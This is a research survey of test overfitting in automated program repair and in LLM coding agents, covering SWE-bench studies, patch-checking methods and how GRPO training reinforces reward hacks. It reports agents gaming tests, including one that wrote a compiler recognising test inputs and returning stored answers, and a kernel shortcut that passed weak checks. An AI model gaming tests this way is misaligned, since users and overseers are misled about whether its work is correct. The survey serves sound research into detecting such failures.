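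More than one repair usually passes the tests. For example, if the expression has to equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2, both "x" and "y − x" work. If the faulty code reads "x − y", Angelix chooses "y − x" because that changes the code less. This is a sensible guess, but only a test with other values could show whether it is right.

Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, ran Angelix and three related tools on a subset of the same student programs. They counted patches that failed at least one held-out test, a stricter measure than the average share of tests passed. Of Angelix's 81 patches, 61 (75 percent) failed, and the other tools' failure rates were between 80 and 87 percent. They also tested the tools on bugs from programming contests, using the tests shown to contestants for repair and the organisers' private tests for evaluation. On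 these bugs, 54 percent of Angelix's patches failed, compared with between 68 and 87 percent for the other tools. Constructing patches more carefully does not prevent overfitting, because the tests are still the tools' only source of information about what the program should do.

Le and colleagues conclude that the size of the guiding suite mattered less for these tools than for GenProg, but their counts only partly support this. On the student programs, the share of Angelix patches that overfitted fell only slightly, from 84 percent with a quarter of the tests to 75 percent with all of them. On the contest programs it fell from 88 to 54 percent, so more tests seem to have helped there. The comparison is rough, because they repeated the runs with partial suites five times and pooled the results.

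Angelix's patches overfitted at nearly the same rate whether KLEE's tests (73 percent) or the instructor's (75 percent) guided the repair. For two of the other tools, the rate rose from about 80 percent with the instructor's tests to about 95 percent with KLEE's. The advantage of human-written tests therefore seems to depend on how a tool searches for patches.

### Larger Java programs

Homework programs of 20 lines are a poor model of real software. Motwani and colleagues repeated the experiment on Defects4J, a collection of 357 bugs that developers made in five open-source Java projects, including a charting library and a compiler. Besides GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, they tested Par, which applies 12 templates taken from human fixes, and SimFix, which combines patterns from past fixes with similar code from the same project.

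The developers' tests guided the repair. To judge the patches, the researchers generated a second suite by running EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, ten times for 30 minutes on the developers' fixed version of each program. They kept only bugs for which the generated suite executed every statement of the methods the developers had changed and at least 80 percent of the surrounding classes. Of the 106 bugs that at least one tool had patched, 71 qualified, with an average of 1,194 held-out tests each.

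| Tool | Patches failing a held-out test | Bugs where the best patch improved the program | Bugs where it made the program worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 75.7% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Par | 86.2% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| SimFix | 53.9% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 80.5% | 32.3% | 41.9% |

The last two columns show how many held-out tests the program passed before and after repair. These figures overstate how well the tools did, because when a tool found several patches for one bug, the researchers counted only the best one.

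The patches passed around 96 percent of the held-out tests on average, compared with 68.7 percent for GenProg on homework, but the unrepaired programs already passed 98.3 percent. In a large program, most tests have nothing to do with the bug, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that a patch is good.

EvoSuite's tests record whatever the developers' version does, including behaviour that nobody required, so a correct patch that behaves differently in such a case would fail. Motwani and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that their method never labels a correct patch wrong. Some of the failures in the table may be correct patches, although probably too few to change the overall result.

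The benefit of larger guiding suites almost disappeared on these programs, where more tests were associated with only very slightly better patches. Smith and colleagues had estimated coverage from the number of tests, but the new study measured it directly. Higher coverage was associated with slightly worse patches for three of the four tools. For GenProg, each extra percentage point of coverage was associated with a 0.02-point drop in the held-out pass rate. One reason may be that the broken program already scores 98, which leaves little room for improvement. Another may be that executing a line more often does not help much if the tests don't check what the line computes.

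The effect of who wrote the tests held up better. This time Motwani and colleagues compared only bugs that a tool had patched with both kinds of tests. For GenProg (12 bugs) and TrpAutoRepair (13 bugs), the developers' tests again led to clearly better patches than the generated ones. Par showed the opposite, but on only two bugs. For 31 of 68 bugs, EvoSuite's tests did not expose the original fault, even though EvoSuite generated them from the fixed version. The next section describes using generated tests to catch wrong patches, and this result suggests that they may miss some.

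### Patches written by language models

Language models can read a description of the problem, so they don't depend on tests alone. *SWE-bench*, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project and judges its patch by tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. The model doesn't see these tests, so many systems have a model write a test from the report and use that test to choose or improve the patch.

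In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured how often patches that pass a model-written test fail the developers' hidden tests. For 449 tasks, they had the same model write both the patch and the test, using two existing systems. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of them (21.8 percent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0 percent.

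They then let the model revise its work when a patch failed the generated test. For up to 15 rounds, the model decided whether the code or the test was wrong and rewrote it. It usually chose the code. Claude gained 22 patches that passed, but 14 of these failed the hidden tests. The overall share of overfitting patches rose to 25.5 percent for Claude and 35.9 percent for GPT-4o.

One of the eight successful tasks had already passed the hidden tests before the revision. The revisions also broke two other solutions that had been right, so the net gain was five solved tasks out of 220 attempts.

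In one task, the administration pages of Django, a framework for building websites, displayed stored JSON data with Python's single quotation marks instead of JSON's double ones. The generated test contained only the example from the bug report. The revised patch converted that example correctly, but it displayed the placeholder for an empty field when a value could not be converted to JSON. The developers' tests include such a value and pass only if the page shows it in its original form.

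Ahmed and colleagues also tried withholding the test, so that the model learned only whether its patch had passed. Claude then gained 18 patches, of which 13 failed the hidden tests. When they removed other diagnostic information as well, it gained 14, of which eight failed. For GPT-4o, the share of failures was higher with the test withheld than with it visible. The groups are too small to rank the settings, but in all of them more than half of the gained patches were wrong. Like the students in Davis, the models could overfit to a test without seeing it, and they needed only repeated attempts and to be told whether each one passed.

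Better tests helped a lot. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the developers' tests, only 5.8 percent of Claude's passing patches and 11.3 percent of GPT-4o's broke older features that other tests covered.

### Errors in the hidden tests

These rates depend on the hidden tests being right, and developers did not write those tests to judge other people's patches. The Django report doesn't mention values that can't be converted to JSON, so a model could only guess what the developers wanted there. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that check details the task never states. The models flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset from which Ahmed and colleagues drew their tasks. After one of the two models loosened the tests for flagged tasks, 61 percent of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some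 of those patches may be wrong and pass only because the tests are now too loose, but part of the overfitting that Ahmed and colleagues counted is probably due to overly strict hidden tests.

The hidden tests also accept some incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that strengthened tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, about 20 percent. In one task, the original test tried only text values as passwords, and 25 patches that mishandled other values passed. The two errors partly cancel out, so the true rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o could be above or below the published one.

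### Newer models

Both of those models were several generations old by late 2026. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated newer models as test writers on 619 tasks with 82,579 patches from coding agents. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 89 percent of the wrong patches but accepted only 50 percent of the correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 5 rejected 86 percent and accepted 67 percent.

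A rough calculation makes these results comparable with the older ones. About a third of the patches in the collection are correct. If GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accept 50 percent of those and at most 11 percent of the wrong ones, up to 31 percent of the accepted patches are wrong. For Claude Opus 5 the figure is about 29 percent. This suggests that filtering patches with a model's own tests is still unreliable on hard tasks. It doesn't rule out improvement, because Lu and colleagues removed tasks that were easy to write tests for, and a stronger model would start with fewer wrong patches.

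On larger programs the gap can be much wider. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a visible suite that tests each feature separately, while a held-out suite tests the same features in combination. For example, the visible tests for a database join tables and group rows separately, and the held-out tests do both in a single query.

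Every model passed nearly all of the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. More rounds of revision did not reliably shrink the gap, and in some settings the largest gaps grew.

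Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it may be ordinary difficulty, since fitting features together is harder than building them one at a time, and the held-out tests are harder by design. At least one agent, however, clearly built for the tests rather than the specification. Asked for a compiler, it wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognise the test inputs and look up the stored answers.

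## Generating new tests to expose wrong patches

When no second test suite exists, a generator such as EvoSuite can produce thousands of extra test inputs, but it cannot determine the right output for each one. In the experiments on student and Java programs, the right outputs came from a correct version of each program. A repair tool working on a new bug has no correct version to run, because its task is to produce one. Software researchers call the difficulty of determining the right outputs the oracle problem.

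The most informative substitute for the missing oracle is the developers' own fix, if it exists. Weaker substitutes are the buggy program, the similarity between two executions, and the expectation that a program should not crash.

### Incomplete fixes and regressions

How much an oracle helps depends on how the patch is wrong. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a function that should add 1 to whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others. The buggy version adds 1 only to numbers from 1 to 4, so it is wrong for 5, 6 and 7. A repair tool has to find the right range, and it could wrongly guess "1 to 6" or "1 to 9".

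| Input | Right output | Buggy program | Patch "1 to 6" | Patch "1 to 9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The patch "1 to 6" is an *incomplete fix*, because it leaves the output for 7 wrong. The patch "1 to 9" repairs all three faulty inputs but introduces a *regression*, because it breaks 8 and 9, which worked before. Some patches are incomplete and also introduce a regression. GenProg's PHP patch introduces a regression, because it stopped an attack by disabling a feature.

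### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

When researchers evaluate repair tools on old bugs, they can run the developers' fixed version on any input they like. Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, used this in DiffTGen, one of the two tools that Le and colleagues compared with human judges. It has three stages:

1. DiffTGen copies the patched program and inserts a dummy statement that runs only if the buggy and patched programs would behave differently at that point.
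2. EvoSuite searches for inputs that reach the dummy statement, and DiffTGen runs both programs on them.
3. If the outputs differ, DiffTGen looks up the right one by running the fixed program. If the patched program is wrong, the patch overfits, and the input and right output become a new test.

One example is a Java method that converts words such as "yes" and "true" to a truth value. It crashed on "tru" when it should have returned false. Nopol, a tool that repairs faulty conditions, changed a check for a capital Y at the start of a three-letter word into a check that always succeeds. This stopped the crash, but the method now returns true for any three characters ending in "es". EvoSuite generated the input "@es", for which the correctly fixed program returns false. The whole process took less than four minutes.

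Xin and Reiss tried DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair tools. Of these, 79 were probably wrong, and DiffTGen exposed 39 of those 79. It can miss incomplete fixes because it checks only inputs on which the patch changes the program's output. In the example above, the patch "1 to 6" changes the output for 5 and 6, and both new outputs are right. The output for 7 is still wrong, but the patch doesn't change it, so DiffTGen would never report the error.

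A simpler method, which would catch this error, compares the patch directly with the fix. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* ran EvoSuite and a second generator, Randoop, 30 times each on the fixed versions of 117 bugs from Defects4J. Each generated test records what the fixed version returns or which exception it raises. The researchers ran every test three times on the fixed version and kept the roughly 4.5 million that passed each time. They ran these tests on 638 patches from 14 repair tools and counted a patch as wrong if it failed any test.

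The tests exposed 274 (72 percent) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong, while DiffTGen exposed 143. That is an improvement of 92 percent, though the paper reports 190 percent. Part of the gain came from exceptions, which DiffTGen ignores because it compares only output values. EvoSuite's tests alone exposed 65 percent of the wrong patches, and Randoop's alone exposed 31 percent. This helps explain why Le and colleagues, who used Randoop and DiffTGen, had found automatic labelling so weak.

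Some wrong patches escaped detection because even a perfect oracle needs inputs that trigger the wrong behavior. Test suites that exposed a wrong patch covered 84 percent of the branches in the faulty code on average, while those that didn't covered 51 percent. The tests did worst on a JavaScript compiler, where they exposed only 9 of 37 wrong patches. The compiler's inputs are complicated data structures, which random generators rarely build correctly.

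The method also exposed errors in earlier labels. Researchers had labelled the other 257 patches correct, but 16 of them failed a test. Ten of the 16 were wrong, and the researchers who had first labelled them agreed. In one case, a tool called CapGen had produced three patches by inserting the same statement in three different places. One matched the developers' fix. The other two placed the statement one or two lines too early, a mistake a reader could easily miss. This put it outside the condition that should have controlled it, and the program ran out of memory on some inputs.

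The remaining six failures were false alarms. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent (6 of 257), but 160 of those patches are identical to the developers' code apart from formatting and comments, so they were very unlikely to fail. Among the 87 correct patches that differ from the developers' fix, the rate is about 7 percent.

The causes of these false alarms will be familiar from kernels:

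- One test set the accuracy of a numerical routine to about −1,397, which is meaningless because the routine compares this setting with absolute values.
- One patch calculated a logarithm as 15.104412573075518, while the developers' version looked it up in a table as 15.104412573075516. The test allowed no tolerance for rounding.
- Two patches raised the right exception from a different function.
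- In two cases the developers' fix was itself flawed. One of these patches reported an invalid number that the fix silently accepted, so the patch was arguably better.

### Using the buggy program as the oracle

When a repair tool is working on a live bug, the developers' fix doesn't exist yet. EvoSuite can instead generate tests from the buggy program and record its current behaviour as the expected output, since the program usually handles most inputs correctly. In the example above, the expected output for 8 would be 7, which is right, so that test would expose the patch "1 to 9". The expected output for 7 would be 6, which is wrong, so that test would reject the correct patch.

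Yu and colleagues tried to separate the good tests from the bad with UnsatGuided, a method for repair tools that construct a patch from the tests, such as Angelix and Nopol. The tool first finds a patch using the developers' tests. UnsatGuided then adds the generated tests one at a time and reruns the tool after each. It keeps the new test if the tool can still find a patch within twice the original time. Otherwise, it drops the test on the assumption that the test contradicts the developers' tests.

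Suppose the developers' tests cover the inputs 0, 1, 7 and 10, and the tool chooses the range "1 to 9". A generated test for 5 wrongly expects 4. No single range contains 1 and 7 but leaves out 5, so the tool finds no patch and UnsatGuided drops the test. A generated test for 8 correctly expects 7, and only the correct range, "1 to 7", satisfies both this test and the developers' tests.

Now suppose the developers' tests cover 0, 1, 6 and 8 instead, and the tool chooses "1 to 6". A generated test for 7 wrongly expects 6, which is what this patch returns. There is no contradiction, so UnsatGuided keeps the test, and the correct patch would then fail it. The method can protect behaviour that already works, but it has no source of correct outputs for the inputs that the bug affects.

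The experiment confirmed this. Yu and colleagues applied UnsatGuided to Nopol on 224 Defects4J bugs, of which Nopol could patch 42. To measure the effect, they used the developers' fixes to correct the expected outputs of the generated tests. By this measure, 19 of Nopol's original patches caused regressions and 13 were incomplete fixes, including six that had both problems. UnsatGuided reduced the regressions for 16 of the 19 and, as far as the tests could show, eliminated them for six. It changed the completeness of only four patches, making two slightly better and two worse.

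The filter worked poorly. According to the paper's counts for each bug, EvoSuite generated about 70,600 tests for the 42 programs, and only 260 expected a wrong output. UnsatGuided dropped 20 of those 260, along with 920 correct tests. It probably dropped some of the correct tests because they slowed Nopol down too much. The method still reduced regressions because nearly all the generated tests were correct.

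Even when a new patch caused fewer regressions, it was seldom correct. Yu and colleagues examined the new patches by hand, one for each bug, and found that only one of the 40 bugs that had a wrong patch now had a correct one. In 14 cases, Nopol's original patch was wrong but no generated test could expose it, even with the expected outputs corrected.

### Similar executions

An earlier version of this work, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017), also tried preferring patches that change the program's behaviour least on generated tests. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that this did not make repair tools more precise. A correct patch should preserve behaviour where the program works and change it where the program fails, so a small overall change is not always a good sign. Xiong and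 colleagues therefore set different requirements for passing and failing tests.

Their method, PATCH-SIM, never looks at outputs for the new inputs. It records a trace, the sequence of statements that the program executes, and measures how far apart two traces a and b are:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (length of their longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer trace)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of statements that occurs in both traces in the same order, possibly with other statements in between. Identical traces have a distance of 0, and traces with no statements in common have a distance of 1.

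PATCH-SIM runs each generated input on the buggy program and finds the developers' test with the most similar trace. If that test passes, PATCH-SIM assumes that the new input works too, and if it fails, that the new input triggers the bug. It discards ties. It then runs all the tests before and after the patch and compares the traces. It rejects the patch in either of two cases:

- the trace of some passing test changes by 0.25 or more;
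- the trace of some passing test changes at least as much as those of the failing tests do on average.

PATCH-SIM is good at catching patches that delete functionality. In one bug in the Java charting library, drawing a pie chart without data raised an exception. The Java version of Kali, the deletion tool, made the drawing method return immediately. The developers' tests all passed because they check only that drawing raises no exception. PATCH-SIM rejects the patch because a test that used to draw a chart now skips nearly all of the drawing code.

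On 139 patches from earlier tools, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of the 110 wrong ones (56 percent) and none of the 29 correct ones. The generated tests contributed little, since the method still rejected 54 using the developers' tests alone. Randoop supplied only about seven usable inputs per patch, and none for some patches.

PATCH-SIM accepted all 29 correct patches, but that is a small sample. When Xiong and colleagues ran it on 194 fixes by human developers, it rejected 16, or 8 percent. A method with that error rate has about a one in twelve chance of accepting 29 correct patches in a row. In ten of the 16 cases, the behaviour of the passing tests had hardly changed, but the developers had reached the same result through different statements, for example by calling another function.

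Similarity can't always separate inputs that trigger a bug from inputs that don't. In the number-range example, the buggy function executes exactly the same statements for 7, which triggers the bug, and for 10, which doesn't. Any new input from 5 upwards is therefore equally close to a failing test and a passing one, so PATCH-SIM discards it. By my reading of its rules, it would accept both wrong patches.

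### Crashes and memory errors

Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, built a patch filter called Opad on the assumption that no program should crash or misuse memory. Opad generates new inputs with a fuzzer, a tool that randomly alters the inputs of existing tests, keeps those that reach new parts of the program, and alters them again. It then runs the buggy and patched programs on every input, and a memory checker reports errors such as reading uninitialised values or failing to release memory.

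Opad rejects a patch only if some input makes the patched program crash where the buggy one did not, or causes more memory errors than before. It doesn't reject a patch for every crash because large programs have other bugs that the patch was never meant to fix. This design lets it detect regressions but not incomplete fixes.

Yang and colleagues tested Opad on 45 bugs in seven large C programs from GenProg's benchmark, with between 452 and 31,904 generated tests for each bug. Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches (75 percent) generated by GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. With Opad rejecting wrong patches, SPR found correct patches for 12 bugs instead of 11. The gain was small because SPR reaches a correct patch only if its search space contains one and Opad rejects every wrong patch that SPR tries first.

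The high detection rate depends on the programming language. In C, patches that remove a safety check, such as those for libtiff, can easily cause memory errors. Java prevents most memory errors, and when Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad to Java, it caught none of their 110 wrong patches. Raising the limit from 20 to 50 generated tests per patch let it catch three.

Even in C, the lack of an oracle limited Opad more than a shortage of inputs did. Yang and colleagues examined the generated tests by hand and found that 2,310 of the 5,967 tests for one bug were relevant to the fault. These tests might have exposed more wrong patches if the correct outputs had been available.

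### Accepted patches on SWE-bench

SWE-bench consists of issues that developers have already resolved, so researchers can also check language models' patches against the developers' fixes. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three coding agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

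The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had edited as part of their fix, not the rest of the project's tests. When Wang and colleagues ran all the tests, 68 of the accepted patches (7.8 percent) broke something that the developers' fix did not. CodeStory's success rate dropped from 62.2 to 57.0 percent. One of its patches for Django was meant to write session data in an older format, but Django's existing function for reading that format couldn't read the result.

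To look for further errors, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which has a language model, GPT-4o mini, write tests that distinguish between two patches. PatchDiff first traces the developers' tests to find functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It selects up to ten of these functions, favouring those closest to the change. For each function, the model receives both patches and the surrounding code and writes ten test files that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff then runs the promising tests 20 times with each patch and removes those whose results vary between runs of the same patch.

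PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6 percent. On a subset of 133 patches, it found a difference for 56, while two conventional test generators found none. Those generators mostly failed to produce any tests, partly because they couldn't set up what the programs needed to run, such as Django's database.

A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the issue did not specify the relevant behaviour. In one of these cases, a chart from the plotting library Matplotlib could not be saved because Python could not save an object attached to it. The model's patch drops the object, so it is missing when the chart is loaded again, whereas the developers' fix keeps it accessible. The only request in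 the issue was to get rid of the error.

Half of the 22 wrong patches caused regressions much like those from the older repair tools. For example, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, is meant to reject points with imaginary coordinates, but a bug made it reject ordinary points too when automatic evaluation was off. The developers fixed the check, whereas CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

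Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 percent of the accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' success rates by about 6 percentage points. This estimate treats all the undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31 percent. The strengthened tests of *SWE-ABS* rejected 20 percent, roughly midway between these figures.

### The oracle that kernels already have

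Comparing the patched program with a correct one is the best-supported of these methods, but it cannot be used on a bug that has not been fixed yet, because no correct version exists. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to DiffTGen, and Xin and Reiss accept that in general a person would have to supply the correct outputs. For a kernel, the reference implementation supplies them from the start, so developers can routinely run a comparison that repair researchers can make only after a bug has been fixed.

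The weaker substitutes are much less useful for kernels. A kernel has no buggy predecessor whose behaviour it should preserve, and it shares few if any statements with the PyTorch reference, so comparing their execution traces would reveal little. Memory checks remain useful because CUDA kernels can make the same memory errors as C programs, but they would not catch GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, which makes no memory errors.

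Inputs are also easier to generate for kernels than for Java programs. EvoSuite took 136 hours to generate tests for 117 Java bugs, and it still failed on the compiler's data structures. A kernel takes arrays of numbers, which a random number generator can fill in moments. The tester must still decide which inputs are valid, or the comparison will produce false alarms like the one with the negative accuracy setting.

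The inputs must also reach the faulty part of the kernel. DiffTGen does this for patches by steering its search towards the code that the patch changed. The ReLU shortcut, for example, applies to only one shape, so a tester who tried a hundred other shapes would find no error, even with negative numbers in every input. To expose the shortcut, the test has to keep the original shape and change the values.

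## Why selection by incomplete tests favours wrong programs

The chance that an accepted program is correct depends on both the tests and the share of candidates that are correct. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are correct, and the tests accept all the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. About 50 of the 990 wrong programs pass, so only 10 of the roughly 60 accepted programs, or 17 percent, are correct. A repair tool that tries the candidates in random order and stops at the first one that passes would return a wrong program about five times out of six.

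A second test suite can help a lot or hardly at all:

| Tests used | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite only | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| First suite, then one that passes 10% of the remaining wrong programs | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| First suite, then one that passes 90% of them | 45 | 10 | 18% |

The two second suites could each accept 5 percent of all wrong programs when used alone, but the less useful one accepts mostly the same wrong programs as the first suite. If a second suite's errors were unrelated to the first's, it would accept only two or three of the 50 wrong programs, and 80 percent of the programs that passed both suites would be correct. Independent errors therefore matter more than the number of tests. Adding random inputs from the same distribution is an extreme case of a dependent suite, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel showed.

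### Plausible and correct patches in real search spaces

The example assumes that correct candidates are rare. Long and Rinard (2016) checked this in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* for two of their own repair tools, SPR and Prophet, on the 69 genuine defects in GenProg's benchmark. Both tools generate the same patches, mostly by changing conditions and replacing values, but try them in a different order. SPR orders them by hand-written rules, while Prophet starts with the patches that a statistical model trained on human fixes rates most likely to be correct.

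For each defect, the tools ran for up to 12 hours and recorded every plausible patch instead of stopping at the first. Long and Rinard did this for the 24 defects that had a correct patch in at least one version of the search space. In its standard version, SPR found the following:

| Programs | Tests per program | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP (13 defects) | 8,471 | 197 | 15 | 7.6% |
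| Six other programs (11 defects) | 12 to 773 | 2,558 | 8 | 0.3% |

Even these shares are too favourable, because for the other 45 defects no version of the search space contained a correct patch, so any plausible patch was wrong. Long and Rinard attribute PHP's better result to its much larger test suite. That suite probably also covers more varied features, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having more tests from the effect of having more independent ones.

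A larger search space made Prophet's results worse. Its standard space contained correct patches for 19 defects, and for 15 of them the first plausible patch it found was correct. Long and Rinard then let it edit ten times as many statements and use more kinds of conditions and replacements. The larger space contained correct patches for 24 defects, but Prophet found a correct patch first for only six. For 11 it found a wrong plausible patch first, and for seven it ran out of time.

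The search order also mattered. With the same patches and tests, SPR found a correct patch first for 11 defects, four fewer than Prophet. Long and Rinard conclude that repair tools need information beyond the test suite. They suggest, among other things, generating new inputs and comparing the program's output with that of other programs that do the same job, such as several image viewers.

Language models produce correct programs more often than these repair tools do. Half of the 100 kernels that Ouyang and colleagues retested were right on every input. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are correct and the tests accept 5 percent of the wrong ones, about 95 percent of the accepted programs are correct. However, users usually want the fastest accepted kernel, and skipping work makes a kernel faster. If the 25 accepted wrong kernels all skip work, they could take the first 25 places in a ranking by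 speed. Sakana's largest speedups may have arisen this way.

### What undecidability explains

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2026) argues that better engineering can't eliminate overfitting. A question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Rice's theorem proves that every question about what a program computes is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Whether a patched program meets its specification is such a question, so no algorithm can always tell correct patches from overfitting ones.

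A reference implementation does not avoid the theorem's limit, because, as Al-Bataineh points out, it is also undecidable whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. But the theorem covers arbitrary programs with unlimited inputs, and Al-Bataineh's exceptions include programs with a finite set of inputs. A kernel for one fixed shape is such a program because it takes a fixed number of values with a fixed number of bits each, so a tester could in principle try every input.

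Testing every possible input is impossible in practice, because the array in the ReLU task holds 1.6 billion numbers, and the number of possible arrays has about 15 billion digits. Knowing how the computation works can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. ReLU treats each number separately, and only about 4.3 billion different single-precision values exist, so three arrays of this size could contain them all. A kernel that passed on those three arrays could still be wrong if it treated some positions differently or let neighbouring numbers affect each other, but a tester could check the code for that.

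For program repair, the lack of a specification is a bigger problem than undecidability. In Al-Bataineh's example, a function should reject inputs of zero or less but returns 0 for them, and a test expects 0 for the input −5. The slides cite Rice's theorem to explain why no oracle could infer the programmer's intention from the tests, but the theorem applies even when the specification is known. Even a checker with unlimited computing power would fail here, because it lacks the information a reference implementation supplies about what the function should do.

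Undecidability also doesn't predict how often accepted programs will be wrong. It applies both to PHP, where 7.6 percent of SPR's plausible patches were correct, and to the other programs, where 0.3 percent were. Al-Bataineh proposes reporting the share of possible inputs that remain unverified. For a kernel tested on five random arrays, that share would be almost 100 percent whether or not the kernel was correct.

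### How training weights a hack

A repair tool uses test results to choose a program, whereas reinforcement learning uses them to change the model that writes the programs. A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards within that group. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used it to train a kernel-writing model with 16 attempts per task. Each attempt receives an advantage:

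advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and a share s of the group passes, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), which is larger when fewer attempts pass.

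Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Seven fail, and one is a hack, meaning a wrong program that earns the reward. The hack gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four of the other attempts are correct instead, the hack and the four correct programs get +0.77 each. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet do. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but the hack's advantage is still more than twice as large when the other seven attempts fail (0.875 against 0.375).

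A rare correct program would get the same +2.65, so the formula does not reward hacks more than correct programs. But on hard tasks, a hack may be the only attempt that gets any reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that models that can tamper with their own check learn to do so most readily when they can rarely get reward honestly. Baronio and colleagues likewise found that a weaker model they tried to train hacked the reward and failed to learn.

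Stricter tests remove the reward for the hack, but if they reject all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Similarly, GenProg found no patches under stronger tests. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that training has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a correct answer.

Many of the failed kernels that Baronio and colleagues saw were only a small fix away from working, so they tried giving partial credit to kernels that compiled or ran. This check was weaker than the incomplete one it replaced, and the model then produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

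### The effect of a speed reward

Rewarding speed separates the hack from the correct programs, in the wrong direction. Baronio and colleagues gave an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup. Suppose again that a group contains one hack, four correct kernels and three failures, and that the correct kernels are exactly as fast as PyTorch, so each earns 1.3. The advantages are then:

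| Reward | Hack | Each correct kernel | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| With speed, if the hack is 10 times as fast as PyTorch | +2.60 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| With speed, if the hack is 374 times as fast | +2.65 | −0.37 | −0.38 |

In the last two rows, the correct kernels have a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely. In this group, that happens whenever the hack's speedup exceeds 4.9. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut had a measured speedup of 374, and at that value a correct kernel gets almost the same advantage as one that doesn't compile.

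A correct kernel with the same speedup would have the same effect, which would be desirable in that case. Capping the speed term would limit the damage from hacks. With a cap of 3, the correct kernels in this group would keep a positive advantage of 0.23, although the hack's advantage would still be 2.16.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

The first theories of training with faulty checks were more optimistic than the base-rate calculation. They treat each error as a matter of chance, so a wrong answer that passes once may fail the next time. Rad and colleagues describe such a check by a single number:

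J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

In Rad and colleagues' model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)², where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and errors in the reward only slow learning. If J is zero, p has no systematic trend, and if J is negative, p rises towards one. They confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a small language model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward.

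The test suite in the opening example accepts all the correct programs and 5 percent of the wrong ones, so J is 0.95. According to this theory, training with it should lead to near-perfect accuracy. The base-rate calculation gives a much worse result because it assumes that the suite gives the same verdict on a program every time. If errors are random, a wrong program earns an average reward of 0.05 and a correct one earns 1, so repeated attempts favour the correct one. With a real test suite, the wrong programs that pass earn 1 every time, so training on that task can't distinguish them from correct ones.

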